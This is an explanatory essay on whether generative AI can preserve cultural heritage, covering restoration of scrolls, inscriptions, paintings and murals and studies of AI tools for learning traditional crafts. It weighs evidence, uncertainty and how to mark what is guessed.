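# Can generative AI preserve cultural heritage and traditional arts?

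## What counts as cultural heritage, and what does a generative model do with it?

Cultural heritage is what people inherit from earlier generations and judge worth keeping. It includes temples, paintings and manuscripts, as well as songs, dances, stories and ways of making things. Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or movement from patterns in its training examples. Museums, research groups and private users now use it to complete damaged murals, describe crafts, attract visitors and create new designs in old styles.

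People disagree sharply about the results. Li Yang, dean of the School of Arts at Peking University, argued in *人工智能可以为文化遗产赋予新生命* (2026) ("AI can give cultural heritage new life") that conservation should do more than stop the past from disappearing, and that AI can help heritage become part of what people create today. Koyah Morgan-Banke, a young artist from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada, works in formline, a way of drawing common to many Indigenous peoples of the Pacific coast, in which one line connects everything in the picture. She called machine-made formline "formline vomit" in Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (2026). Stavroula Fotopoulou, a Greek heritage official, asked in the Hellenic Ministry of Culture's *Living Heritage and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme of a conference in Athens,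 whether generative AI helps younger generations take up a tradition or threatens to "freeze" its growth.

Much of the disagreement between Li and Morgan-Banke comes from their having different cases in mind. Li is thinking mostly of broken murals and vanished cities, while Morgan-Banke is talking about strangers who generate designs in a style her older sister taught her to draw.

### Objects and practices

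Tangible heritage is the older legal idea. UNESCO's *World Heritage Convention* (1972) covers monuments, groups of buildings and sites, and in ordinary use the term "tangible heritage" also includes movable objects such as scrolls and statues. A conservator working on a mural tries to keep it from changing.

UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003) defines intangible cultural heritage, also called living heritage, in Article 2 as the "practices, representations, expressions, knowledge, skills" that communities, groups and in some cases individuals recognise as part of their cultural heritage, together with the associated instruments, objects and places. The article lists oral traditions, performing arts, rituals and festivals, knowledge of nature, and traditional craftsmanship. It adds that communities pass this heritage from generation to generation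 and constantly recreate it as their surroundings and history change.

So the definition includes both change and recognition by the people concerned. UNESCO's *What is Intangible Cultural Heritage?* (2011) says that nobody else can decide for a community that a practice is its heritage. It also describes how Sbek Thom, a Cambodian shadow theatre with leather puppets, changed from a ritual in the fifteenth century into an art form. Restoring the fifteenth-century version would undo part of the tradition.

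This is why the Convention uses the term safeguarding, which it defines as "measures aimed at ensuring the viability of the intangible cultural heritage". These measures include documentation, research, teaching and revival. Rieks Smeets, a former secretary of the Convention, traced the term's history in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention* (2025). It had a narrower sense in UNESCO's 1989 recommendation on folklore, where it chiefly meant documenting and archiving, along with protecting the interests of researchers. A conference in Washington criticised that text in 1999. At a meeting in Turin in 2001, the anthropologist Lourdes Arizpe won general support for treating this heritage as performance and process. In 2002 a group of Dutch experts added recognition by tradition bearers, the people who practise a tradition and pass it on.

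Barkcloth making in Uganda, a technique older than weaving, shows how much the 1989 and 2003 standards differ in practice. Production slowed after traders brought cotton cloth in the nineteenth century, and makers have revived the craft only in recent decades. A museum could have kept a flawless piece of barkcloth throughout that time while the number of people able to make another fell. It would have done its job by the 1989 standard, but only a small part of its job by the 2003 standard.

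A cultural practice can have few people to carry it on. China recognises more than 100,000 items of living heritage and over 90,000 official bearers, according to Xinhua's *What to know about UNESCO intangible cultural heritage meeting in China's Xiamen* (2026). That is roughly one bearer per item on average, though the count excludes people who practise without official recognition.

The definition's drafters never settled what a "community" is. Smeets recounts that in 2021 the body that evaluates nominations still had to ask whether government authorities could count as part of one. Anyone who proposes to let the community judge an AI project, as UNESCO's planned guidance on AI may well do, faces the same problem.

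### How a generative model works

Not all AI in heritage work is generative, and official enthusiasm for "AI" is often about the non-generative kind. China's heritage plan for 2026 to 2030 expands the use of AI, and the example in Xinhua's *AI, other technologies to play bigger role in cultural heritage protection* (2026) is a satellite whose recognition software spots illegal construction near protected sites. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025) makes the same distinction and mentions Transkribus, a program that archives use to turn images of handwriting into text. Such software sorts or reads what already exists, whereas a generative model learns statistical patterns from examples and produces new material that fits them.

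The first step is to turn the examples into numbers. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A recording is a series of air pressure measurements, and a filmed dance can become a table of joint positions in each frame. This leaves out anything that nobody measured or wrote down. For example, a photograph of a paper-cut doesn't show how hard the cutter pressed or which festival the piece was for.

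The next step is training. The model is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it "learns" only in the sense that training adjusts them. For text and much music, the training program gives the model the beginning of an example, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program compares this prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters to make the real one slightly more probable. For images, a common method is to add random speckle to a picture and train the model to estimate what was added. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the parameters reflect which shapes, notes or words tend to go together.

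A model produces something new by sampling. Suppose that after a certain phrase of a folk tune, the model gives the note G a probability of 60 percent, A 30 percent and B 10 percent. The program picks one of these notes at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the tune and repeats the process for the next note. Image generators that remove speckle start from pure noise and clean it up in steps until a picture is left. Different random choices or different starting noise give a different result, which need not match any example in the collection.

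Users steer the process with a prompt, usually a written request. The prompt also becomes numbers, which shift the probabilities, so "a red paper-cut of a rooster" makes some shapes more likely and others less likely. The prompt does not change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes them by training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised collection, such as 500 scans from one workshop. The model keeps most of what it had learned about paper, edges and symmetry, while its probabilities move towards the workshop's style. If the collection has very few examples, the model may start to produce near-copies of them.

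Generative models reproduce common patterns better than rare ones. In a collection of 10,000 paper-cuts, for example, 9,900 might come from a large region and 100 from one valley with its own style. Training lowers the average error over the whole collection, and the valley's work makes up only a hundredth of it, so small improvements to the regional style can outweigh large mistakes about the valley's. Rare motifs may also be missing from the valley's examples. A motif found in one of every 200 regional paper-cuts will appear about fifty times in the collection. If a valley motif is equally rare within its own style, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the 100 examples contains it, and the model then cannot learn it from that collection.

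Sampling can widen the gap. If the model has learned the proportions exactly and a user asks only for "a paper-cut", the valley's style should appear once in a hundred tries. But developers often set their systems to favour likely results, because those look cleaner. Text generators do this with a setting called temperature, and image generators have other settings with a similar effect. At a temperature of one half, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The valley's share falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,800, so hardly anyone will see the style, even though it is still in the model.

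A model may still be able to reproduce a rare tradition. What it learns about folded symmetry from the region carries over to the valley, and developers can show it the scarce examples more often during training. A user can also ask for the valley by name, but this works only if the captions in the training collection named the valley.

### Four uses, four kinds of success

The debate runs together at least four jobs that people give these models.

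Restoring a damaged work means filling in what has been lost. A restoration succeeds if it recovers what was there or, where the evidence runs out, makes that clear. A beautiful infill fails if the painter never painted it. A building of which only the foundations remain might have had several different roofs, and Li values AI because it can quickly draw each of them for scholars to compare. Though enthusiastic, he is strict about how such images are made. He wants them built in three layers, one for physical and documentary evidence, one for scholarly inference and one for artistic imagination, and he wants every image to show which parts an algorithm made.

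Documentation aims to produce a faithful record of a practice that other people can find and use. The Athens conference covered language models, motion capture and computer vision as aids to recording oral traditions, performances and crafts. A generative model's ability to invent plausible material is a liability in this work. If it fills a gap in the transcript of a sung epic with a line that sounds right, it damages the record, and later readers may be unable to tell. Editing the written material around a practice is also difficult. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* describes HAZEL, a tool for making heritage guidance more accessible, and reports that a copyeditor who checked its work by hand found it limited in cultural sensitivity and in handling technical material. Under the 2003 definition, even a perfect record is only a means of keeping a practice alive.

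Presentations of heritage to the public should be judged by what visitors understand afterwards. At a touring show of Beijing temple art, described in Xinhua's *入画入戏入心* (2026), visitors swept a sensor torch across huge digital murals to make the gods of the Fahai Temple appear, and used AI modelling to design a guardian-spirit fridge magnet in a few minutes. The curator, Wu Xiaohu, hopes that passive viewers will start to explore and take part. That may happen, but the article's evidence, one pleased tourist from Denmark and the curator's own account, shows only that the exhibition was fun, not what anybody learned about the murals. There is some reason to doubt that they learned much. *GatheringSense* (2026), a project that uses AI imagery to explain the gatherings of Chinese literati, reviews earlier work and concludes that existing generation methods often miss the meanings of traditional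 practices.

Making new work in a traditional style is the use that angers Morgan-Banke, and it is also the hardest to score. *LacAIDes* (2025), a paper on lacquerware, describes two tools for this: HarmonyCut, which turns a user's vague idea into a paper-cut design, and AIFiligree, which generates patterns and three-dimensional structures for filigree, the craft of ornamental wirework. A small project in Mali used AI to help make twelve songs about peace. Its report, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Musical Heritage and the Construction of Peace Narratives* (2026), says the work strengthened identity and started conversations between generations, but leaves lasting effects for longer studies to assess.

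Such work can be judged by its product or by its effect on the skill. The paper on lacquerware lists it as an advantage of AIFiligree that the tool streamlines a labour-intensive craft. For safeguarding, though, the labour is a large part of what needs to be kept, since UNESCO puts passing on knowledge ahead of making any particular song or object. The two views can be compatible if the software only sketches and an apprentice still bends the wire, because the hand skill survives and the shop may get more orders. But if the software replaces the years an apprentice would have spent learning to design, that skill is lost, even though the finished brooch won't show it. Success therefore has to include whether tradition bearers accept the work and whether they still have pupils and an income. Theories of authenticity differ on whether the result can belong to the tradition.

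We can learn little about one of these jobs from evidence about another. A model that fills cracks in a fresco well may not help preserve a dance that only three elderly teachers still teach, and objections to using AI to counterfeit formline art don't apply to software that transcribes old handwriting.

### Distortion and homogenisation

Critics also tend to conflate distortion, where a model gets a tradition's forms, rules or meanings wrong, with homogenisation, where its output reduces variety between traditions or within one. A UNESCO expert group wants governments to counter what it calls algorithmic homogenisation, according to *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture* from NEMO, a network of European museum organisations.

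Suppose three villages each sing the same wedding song to a different melody. One model gets each melody wrong in a different way, so every singer would object, but its output still includes three distinct melodies. A second model always reproduces the first village's melody note for note when asked for the song. It makes no mistakes, but it leaves out the other two melodies.

Distortion and homogenisation call for different tests. A singer from the right village can catch distortion in a single output. A fixed template cannot replace that singer's judgement, because communities with a living tradition also depart from the old form, and a departure is not automatically an error. Detecting homogenisation requires gathering many outputs and comparing their variation with the variation among human performers. Fixing one fault can also cause the other. If a developer fine-tunes a model on one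 celebrated singer's recordings, the model may well get the notes right but produce that singer's version every time.

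## Can AI recover damaged or lost works without inventing them?

Restoring a damaged work has a right answer, because the lost part had a specific appearance or wording. A model can recover it only if some trace survives. The ink on a burnt scroll is still there, although nobody can see it. A Roman inscription may be missing words, but many other inscriptions repeat the same phrases. A painting that burned in 1945 may have left little more than a black-and-white photograph. The less the surviving evidence shows, the more a model fills in from its training examples, and the result can look just as finished as one based on good evidence.

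### Reading ink inside burnt scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonized the papyrus scrolls in the library of a villa at Herculaneum. Excavators found them in the eighteenth century, and people ruined many by trying to unroll them. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) counts 659 inventory numbers for unopened material, including 179 scrolls that may be complete or nearly so. The texts that scholars have identified so far survive nowhere else, so readers could not detect an invented passage by comparing it with another copy.

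X-rays pass through a closed Herculaneum scroll, but they barely show the writing. The scribes used carbon-based ink and the papyrus is now carbon too, so the two absorb X-rays almost equally, as Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues explain in *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri* (2026). Inked and bare areas differ only faintly, in texture and surface shape.

Since 2023 the Vesuvius Challenge, an open contest, has awarded cash prizes for finding that difference. Software first traces each turn of the rolled sheet through the three-dimensional scan, and annotators correct it where it jumps to a neighbouring layer. The software then flattens the sheet, and a model estimates, patch by patch, where there is ink. Finally, papyrologists, who study texts on papyrus, read the resulting image.

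The training examples came from fragments that broke off during old attempts at unrolling. Their writing is exposed, and infrared photographs show it clearly. The researchers aligned each photograph with an X-ray scan of the same fragment so the training program could compare the model's predictions with the real ink.

The ink model cannot infer a missing letter from the letters around it, as a model trained on whole lines of Greek might. Its input is a square about 0.6 millimetres wide, too small to hold a letter, and its training labels contained no alphabet, words or transcriptions. It can still make mistakes, such as marking a crack as ink, but these are unlikely to form readable Greek. In this respect it is more like handwriting-recognition software than an image generator.

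Vesuvius Challenge (2024) relied on this argument when it awarded its first grand prize, for fifteen columns of the scroll PHerc. Paris. 4. It also pointed out that competing teams using different models and training labels had produced extremely similar images of the same area.

Better evidence came in June 2026 from a finer scan of that scroll, which made the ink directly visible as bright deposits on the papyrus. These deposits match the earlier text one-to-one, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026). The 2023 teams had no access to the new scan, so the comparison is a real test of what their models found. The organisers have since unwrapped about 140 columns of the same scroll.

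The scroll in that title is PHerc. 1667, and "entire" means everything that survives of it. Earlier attempts to open the scroll had reduced its diameter from 4.9 to 2 centimetres, and only the lower parts of 22 columns remain. They belong to a treatise on ethics that names Aristocreon, a Stoic philosopher. Nine papyrologists transcribed the text. They accepted a reading only if the traced surface fitted the papyrus layer closely, the letters kept their shape when the model was run again, and the readers endorsed it independently or reached a consensus. They put a dot under uncertain letters and square brackets around letters they restored where the papyrus is missing. About 33 of the 860 square centimetres of writing surface hold traces they could not securely decipher.

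An expert's expectations could influence the result through the choice of training labels. Training on fragments gave only faint traces in PHerc. 1667, so Angelotti and colleagues adapted the model in five rounds. In each round, an expert reviewed the model's predictions and chose convincing traces as labels for the next. Someone who knows Greek letters may find half an alpha more convincing than an equally strong smudge. The researchers therefore ran the successive models on a column they had kept out of training, and more text became visible each time. But nobody has a picture of the true ink in that column, so they could not count the errors.

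A more recent improvement has the same limitation. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that searched for better model designs. One design nearly doubled the score on PHerc. 1667 after training only on a different scroll. But the score measures agreement with labels made from earlier model output, so it could rise without the model detecting the real ink any more accurately. This is a reason to be careful about single letters, but it casts little doubt on whole sentences, because the small window and the separate readers both make it hard to invent one.

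Several teams found the letters τοδιαυτο in the Herculaneum scroll PHerc. 306B, but the strokes that followed could have been a mu or a nu. Papyrologists could not agree on a reading for almost a month, as Henderson and Nicolardi recount in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (2026). Then Liam Warner, a software engineer, and Nicola Bodill, a student of ancient languages, submitted a clearer image with a diagonal stroke, which showed that the letters were alpha and iota. The phrase is probably the Greek for "that which is in itself desirable", which also occurs in Aristotle. A language model might have suggested the phrase at once, and it would have been a good guess, but this reading rests on a visible stroke, with the parallel in Aristotle as further support.

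In November 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge awarded prizes for the first readable letters in three more scrolls, including the words "of this man". Progress is still slow, and PHerc. 1667 took about 775 hours of manual work, or about 25 hours for each of its 31 turns. The next grand prize, announced in the Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*, requires another complete scroll with no more than eight hours of human input. In some scrolls the models find little or no convincing ink, and the organisers often can't tell whether the scan, the tracing or the model is at fault. These blanks are frustrating, but they are much safer than fluent text invented by a model.

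### Guessing the missing words of inscriptions

When part of an inscribed stone is lost, a scanner can't recover the missing letters. Historians fill the gap by comparing the text with similar inscriptions, and two Google DeepMind models do much the same with statistics. Ithaca (2022) works on ancient Greek, and its successor, Aeneas (2025), works on Latin.

The model learns by predicting letters hidden in known inscriptions. For a real gap, the software uses the model's probabilities to build and rank whole candidate restorations. Aeneas can also handle gaps of unknown length, and it uses photographs of the stone when estimating where an inscription came from.

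How well AI can restore a damaged text depends on what is missing. Many Roman tombstones open with DIS MANIBVS, "to the spirits of the dead". If a stone reads DIS MAN and then has a gap of four letters, the rest is almost certain. If the gap falls on the dead person's name, the model can only suggest common names. It therefore restores formulas that historians already know more reliably than details recorded only on that stone.

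Researchers test such models by hiding letters in inscriptions that they kept out of training. For gaps of up to ten characters, Aeneas included the correct restoration in its top twenty suggestions 73 percent of the time, or 58 percent when the gap's length was unknown (Google DeepMind, 2025). This makes Aeneas useful to a specialist who can judge the suggestions. These results don't justify printing the first suggestion, since all twenty were wrong in more than a quarter of cases even when the length was known.

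Restoration is more accurate when a specialist works with the model. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022) reports that, in tests of Ithaca, historians working alone restored 25 percent of the damaged texts correctly, the model alone restored 62 percent, and historians who could consult the model restored 72 percent. These figures count a single chosen answer, so they can't be compared with the top-twenty figures for Aeneas.

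The researchers tested Aeneas with 23 historians. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* reports that historians working with the model did better at restoring texts and placing them geographically than either the historians or the model alone. The historians found the parallels Aeneas suggested useful in 90 percent of cases, and their confidence rose by 44 percent. Higher confidence alone would be worrying, because a fluent wrong suggestion can also reassure people, but the answers on these two tasks improved as well.

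Aeneas also dates inscriptions to within 13 years of the ranges that historians had given. Experts working alone were off by about 31 years, according to Ammon News' *Meet Aeneas, Google DeepMind's AI For Decoding Ancient Texts*. Accuracy here is measured against earlier scholarship rather than known dates, so if historians have misdated a whole class of inscriptions, the model will probably repeat their mistake and still score well.

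The researchers also tried Aeneas on the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, a text whose date is disputed. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Aeneas AI helps historians quickly restore and interpret Roman inscriptions* reports that Aeneas produced a spread of probabilities with two peaks instead of one date. Historians are also divided over the date, which a single answer would have hidden.

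### Rebuilding paintings from a copy or a photograph

In 1715 officials in Amsterdam cut strips from all four sides of Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* to fit it on a wall in the town hall. The widest strip, about 60 centimetres from the left side, included two men and a boy. The strips have never been found, but a much smaller seventeenth-century copy, attributed to Gerrit Lundens, shows the whole composition.

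In 2021 Robert Erdmann, a scientist at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, used this copy to rebuild the edges. Software matched points in the copy with the same points in the original and corrected the perspective where Lundens had distorted it. A neural network compared the area that the two paintings share and learned how Lundens's colours and brushwork correspond to Rembrandt's. Erdmann then applied this conversion to the parts that survive only in the copy. The museum printed the new strips and mounted them around the original for some months.

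Lundens painted the figures from the uncut picture, so the evidence for them is good. The evidence for the brushwork is indirect, because Erdmann could check the conversion against Rembrandt's own work in the middle of the painting but not at the missing edges. The conversion also keeps any mistakes Lundens made. If he simplified a face, the network gives it a surface like Rembrandt's, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

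Less evidence survives of Gustav Klimt's Faculty Paintings, *Philosophy*, *Medicine* and *Jurisprudence*. Klimt made the three large canvases for the University of Vienna, and a fire destroyed them in an Austrian castle in 1945. The evidence is mainly black-and-white photographs, along with sketches, a colour print of one figure from *Medicine*, and descriptions by critics who saw the canvases. Google Arts & Culture and the Belvedere museum in Vienna published coloured versions in 2021. Emil Wallner, an engineer, trained a model on colour images that included Klimt's surviving paintings, and Franz Smola, a curator, collected the written descriptions that guided the colouring.

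The photographs record the drawing but not the colour, because a black-and-white image keeps only the brightness of each point. Under a standard formula for converting colour to grey, a pure bright red and a fairly dark green both become 76 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many photographic plates of the period also barely responded to red, which makes the problem worse. A model given the value 76 has to choose a colour based on what usually appears in similar places in other pictures.

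A critic's remark can correct the model's choice of colour. If someone who saw *Philosophy* wrote that part of it was green, that should override the model's default. But "green" covers hundreds of shades, and no critic described every square metre. The coloured versions are useful because they show what the paintings might have looked like, when the alternative is a black-and-white image. They can't show how Klimt used colour in these works, because in most places the colour is based on other works by him and others.

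### Filling a hole in a mural

The Mogao caves near Dunhuang, in north-western China, hold Buddhist murals painted over about a thousand years. Paint has flaked off many of them, and digital restorers use a method called inpainting to fill the gaps in photographs of the walls.

Suppose a patch has fallen away where a bodhisattva, a Buddhist holy figure, was holding something. A restorer first marks the missing area with a mask, which defines the pixels the program may change. The program fills only that area with random speckle, and an image model cleans it up in steps, as it would for a whole picture. After each step, the program puts back the real pixels outside the mask, so the fill has to meet the lines and colours around it. The speckle eventually becomes fingers, a sleeve and perhaps a lotus.

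The surrounding paint limits some parts of the fill much more than others. If the outline of a sleeve enters the hole on one side and leaves it on the other, there are few plausible ways to connect the two ends. But if an object in the figure's hand lies entirely inside the hole, the model draws whatever such figures usually hold in its training images, and it may draw a different object if it starts from different random noise.

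Researchers compare methods by damaging good images on purpose, so that they know the right answer. A set of Dunhuang images that Tianxiu Yu and colleagues released in 2019 pairs pictures of cave paintings with copies that have artificial holes. A program scores each fill by how closely it matches the paint that the hole covered. This is a fair way to find out which of two methods continues lines and patterns better, but a high score doesn't show that a method has filled a real loss correctly.

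Random artificial damage is an imperfect test of AI restoration because real damage isn't random. Damp damages the foot of a wall and smoke the ceiling, while visitors touch what they can reach and thieves take the finest faces. An artificial hole in a painted lotus often leaves some petals showing, but real damage may have removed every lotus in that part of the cave. The tests of Aeneas have a similar weakness because they hide letters at random, whereas Romans sometimes chiselled out the name of a disgraced emperor.

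The scoring can also mislead. Suppose the object a figure held is lost, and 60 percent of comparable figures hold a lotus while 40 percent hold a vase. Take one pixel that is bright (1) if the object is a lotus and dark (0) if it is a vase. A common score is the squared difference between the model's fill and the truth. A model that always paints the lotus has an average error of 0.4, while one that paints a grey value of 0.6 has an average error of 0.24. The best score therefore goes to a blurred mixture of lotus and vase that no painter made. Other scores reward realistic-looking fills, so they favour a crisp lotus whether or not this figure held one.

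The third problem, which even a perfect scoring rule wouldn't solve, is that an average over many test images is weak evidence about any one hole. If a method gets one painted hand in ten wrong, a restorer can't tell from the picture which one it is. To find out, the restorer needs evidence about the wall itself. The French scholar Paul Pelliot's expedition photographed the Dunhuang caves in 1908, and some of those pictures may show paint that has since disappeared. Researchers could withhold such a photograph from the model, have it fill in the present damage, and compare the result with the photograph. This would test the model on real damage, but only damage that occurred after 1908.

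### Showing which parts are guesses

Critics of digital restoration object that a plausible fill hides the gap in the original. Visitors who see a bare patch of plaster can tell that something is missing and that nobody knows what it was. Once a complete image is available, publishers will tend to use it in books and on websites, and readers may come to believe that the lotus was part of the original mural. Defenders can answer that the software, unlike repainting, never touches the wall. This is a real advantage, but most people will only ever see Dunhuang in pictures.

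Conservators had to repair damaged paintings without passing off their own work as the original long before AI. In the 1940s the Italian restorer Cesare Brandi and his colleagues in Rome began to fill missing areas of paintings with fine vertical lines. The lines blend into the picture from a distance but are visible up close, so viewers can tell which parts were restored.

The London Charter, a set of principles for computer-generated images of heritage that specialists first drew up in 2006, contains a similar principle. Viewers should be able to tell whether an image shows an object's present state, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. The makers should also record their decisions and reasons. Li Yang's three layers of evidence, inference and imagination apply the same idea within a single image.

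Following the Charter resolves the objection only if the record stays with the picture. A careful report in an archive doesn't help someone who sees a cropped copy on a phone. Marking the filled areas in the image itself, or letting viewers switch the fill off, works much better.

The scroll readers do best by this standard. They mark their doubts with dots and brackets in the transcription itself, so anyone who copies the Greek text copies those marks too. Each point on the flattened sheet can also be traced to its position in the original scan, and the scans and code are public, so other scholars can check the readings. Angelotti and colleagues, who read one scroll's title as Philodemus's *On Gods*, Book 8, warn that the predicted strokes in that scroll show roughly where the ink is, not the exact shape of the letters.

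Aeneas gives the historian a ranked list of suggestions and highlights the parts of the input that influenced each one. Some of this can get lost in publication. Editors of inscriptions put restored letters in square brackets, which don't show whether the letters came from a parallel text, a scholar's hunch or a model's fourth suggestion. Editors would have to give the source in a note.

The *Night Watch* strips were separate panels, so visitors could see where Rembrandt's canvas ended, and the Rijksmuseum explained the method. Within a strip, though, visitors could not tell what Lundens recorded from what the network supplied. The coloured Klimts distinguish evidence from invention even less clearly. Their makers described their sources, but nothing in the images marks the areas where the only evidence for a colour was a shade of grey.

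Mural restorers could meet the Charter's basic requirement with almost no extra work by publishing the mask with the image, since the mask already marks exactly which pixels the model produced. They could also run the model fifty times and show how much the fills differ. If the sleeve looks the same in every version but the hand holds a lotus in some and a vase in others, viewers can see that the surviving paint supports the sleeve but not the object in the hand. Matching fills could still be wrong, because all fifty versions come from the same training images, but the restorer should leave the plaster bare where the fills differ.

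## Do generative tools help people learn and practise a tradition?

A craft or a way of singing, unlike a mural, survives only if new people learn it. Supporters argue that generative tools can help with this too, by attracting people who would otherwise never have tried to learn.

### The argument for generation

The argument starts from the shortage of learners in many traditions. One reason for it may be that a beginner's first attempt is slow and usually ugly. A generative model makes the attempt quick and the result fairly attractive, so more people try. People who have made something of their own in a tradition care about it more than people who have only seen it in a museum. Some of those who try will go on to learn the practice properly and become practitioners.

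Generative tools could attract new pupils to a craft even if the model isn't very good at the tradition. A lacquer pattern with a mistake in it can still bring a student into a workshop, where a master can point the mistake out. If 2,000 museum visitors tried a pattern generator and one in 500 took up the craft, that would make four new pupils, which would matter a great deal if the craft had only five recognised masters. But if none of the visitors took it up, the craft would gain no practitioners, however much they enjoyed the generator.

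Another version of the argument is that fresh designs sell better, so makers earn more and young people see that they could make a living from the craft.

### Why traditions lose practitioners

At least some crafts have a shortage of practitioners. *Using AI for Economic Upliftment of Handicraft Industry* (2019) cites a United Nations figure of a 30 percent fall in the number of Indian artisans over thirty years. In *Cultural Erosion or Innovation?* (2025), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues count only five officially certified inheritors of Huayao cross-stitch, a dense embroidery that Yao women make in the mountains of Hunan, in south-central China. The 18 embroiderers they interviewed averaged 56 years old, and nearly nine in ten had started between the ages of 10 and 15.

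The causes of decline fit the argument less well. Indian artisans who can't reach new markets end up in unskilled city jobs. *LacAIDes* explains that lacquerware takes a long time to make and uses costly materials, so few people buy it for everyday use. A piece of Huayao cross-stitch takes one to two years and hundreds of thousands of stitches. A pattern generator doesn't shorten the stitching or make lacquer cheaper. If young people stay away because a craft pays badly, making it easier to try will mostly lead more people to try it once without taking it up.

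The paper on Indian handicrafts does put some of the blame on design, arguing that old motifs and colours reduce artisans' sales. Its researchers used a program that built geometric block-print patterns from rules, and a model that filtered out the weaker ones. They report that people liked the results significantly more than traditional designs. This gives some support to the argument about customers, but a printer's income depends on what people buy, and they may not buy the patterns they like.

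### A cheaper first attempt at what?

Generative tools can make it easier to produce a design. Glazko and Mankoff (2025), in *Case Study of GAI for Generating Novel Images for Real-World Embroidery*, point out that existing embroidery software helps people convert a picture into stitches but doesn't help them make a suitable picture. An image generator could help make the picture, but the user would still have to embroider it or have a machine do it.

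The lacquerware project went further, from the first idea to a finished object. Its researchers wanted to make lacquer objects that respond to pressure or temperature, with an electrical circuit in the shape of a traditional pattern. They first asked six artisans and four students to design one with paper, scissors and copper foil. The artisans worried about the wiring, and the students didn't know the patterns.

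The researchers then built software to help with both. A user types a theme such as "harmony", and a language model suggests subjects, such as a lotus or a lilac, and writes prompts for the one the user picks. An image model fine-tuned on 946 lacquer patterns, which three experienced artisans had checked, then draws the pattern. Conventional software turns the outlines into conducting lines, checks their width and spacing, and exports a file for a laser cutter.

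*LacAIDes* tested its software in a month-long workshop with 34 people, three artisans and 31 students. An expert craftsman taught them the whole process of making lacquerware by hand, and they used the software to design the circuits. All three artisans finished, but only 11 of the students did. Raw lacquer can cause skin allergies and the work is slow, but the paper doesn't report how many people left for either reason.

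On the last day, the fourteen remaining participants filled in standard questionnaires. They gave the software 78 out of 100 for usability and 81 for supporting creativity, but only 51 on the two questions about how easy it was to learn. They also reported a high mental workload. Their average score of 18 out of 20 for their own performance is hard to interpret, because the researchers state that a high score means people felt they had done badly, but then conclude that the participants felt they had done well.

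None of these questionnaires measures skill at lacquering. If the students did improve, it was probably mostly because of the craftsman who taught them. The scores also exclude the 20 students who quit, who probably enjoyed the month less than those who stayed.

The researchers had no control group because no similar tool existed for comparison, but they could have asked half the participants to design their circuits on paper. This comparison would also have shown whether the software affects how many people stay to the end, which matters more to the safeguarding argument than any of the scores.

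One student's comments suggest that the slow, traditional part of making lacquerware, which the software did not speed up, has its own value. He said the long process made him feel how much effort and wisdom the craft contains, while the digital part made it more interesting and connected it to the present.

At a workshop in Mali, people could make a first attempt at a song without playing an instrument. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Musical Heritage and the Construction of Peace Narratives* describes the three-day workshop for 30 people, mostly from ministries, youth groups and women's organisations, with five students of traditional music. They used chatbots to write and translate lyrics in languages such as Bambara and Tamasheq, and made the recordings with Suno, a program that generates music from written prompts.

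Their early prompts, such as "African music with drums", produced stereotyped results. Later prompts were more specific. One asked for a melody on the kora, a West African harp, over a repeating figure on the balafon, a wooden xylophone, at 125 beats per minute. Each of the twelve final songs took 8 to 12 attempts.

The participants learned something from this. They had to know what a kora and a balafon can do in an arrangement, and listen critically enough to reject most of the output. But these are a record producer's skills, and they don't enable anyone to play the kora.

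Thirteen of the 30 people answered a survey after the workshop. Their average satisfaction was 4.15 out of 5, and about 85 percent thought the songs reflected Malian heritage authentically. About 80 percent felt able to make new pieces with the software with little or no help. The survey didn't test whether anyone could sing or play a traditional piece better than before.

The researchers acknowledge these limits, noting that the most enthusiastic people may have been the ones who answered and that the novelty of AI may have lifted everyone's mood. Bringing officials, young people and musicians together might have started the same conversations without any software. The researchers call for control groups in future work. A fair control group would give thirty similar people the same three days with a kora player and drums, but without AI.

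### Does taking part build interest?

The best evidence that taking part builds interest comes from *Gen-Diaolou* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of visitors learning about the diaolou of Kaiping, in southern China. Diaolou are fortified towers that mix Chinese and Western styles, built with money from emigrants in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Visitors first read about the towers and question a chatbot that plays Huang Bixiu, who built one of them. Then they generate pictures of a scene from the past, a threat to the towers and a way of protecting them. The software expands each idea into a detailed prompt and removes anything that doesn't fit the history, such as an alien attack that one early user asked for.

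In a pilot study, the average score of 18 people on a quiz about towers rose from 7.8 to 13.9 out of 15. The study had no control group, so the gain mainly shows that people learn from time spent reading about the subject, not that the generative tool helped.

The main study, at a museum, had a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to two groups of 13, and both groups used the same background material and chatbot. One group then generated pictures, while the control group sketched its ideas and wrote short descriptions. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of the chatbot's value, but it tests whether generating pictures has any benefit over drawing and writing by hand.

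Generating pictures instead of sketching made no clear difference to factual knowledge. On ten factual questions, the people who sketched improved by 2.8 answers and those who generated pictures by 2.4, a gap that could easily be chance. The group that generated pictures improved more on ten questions about concepts, by 2.2 answers compared with 1.3. They also did better on a new quiz a week later, averaging 8.8 out of 10 compared with 7.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either of these last two differences.

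The two groups attended separate sessions, so a livelier discussion in one could account for part of the gap. The software also added architectural details when it expanded people's ideas, and one participant said this felt like a kind of review. Sketchers might have done just as well if they had read the same extra paragraphs.

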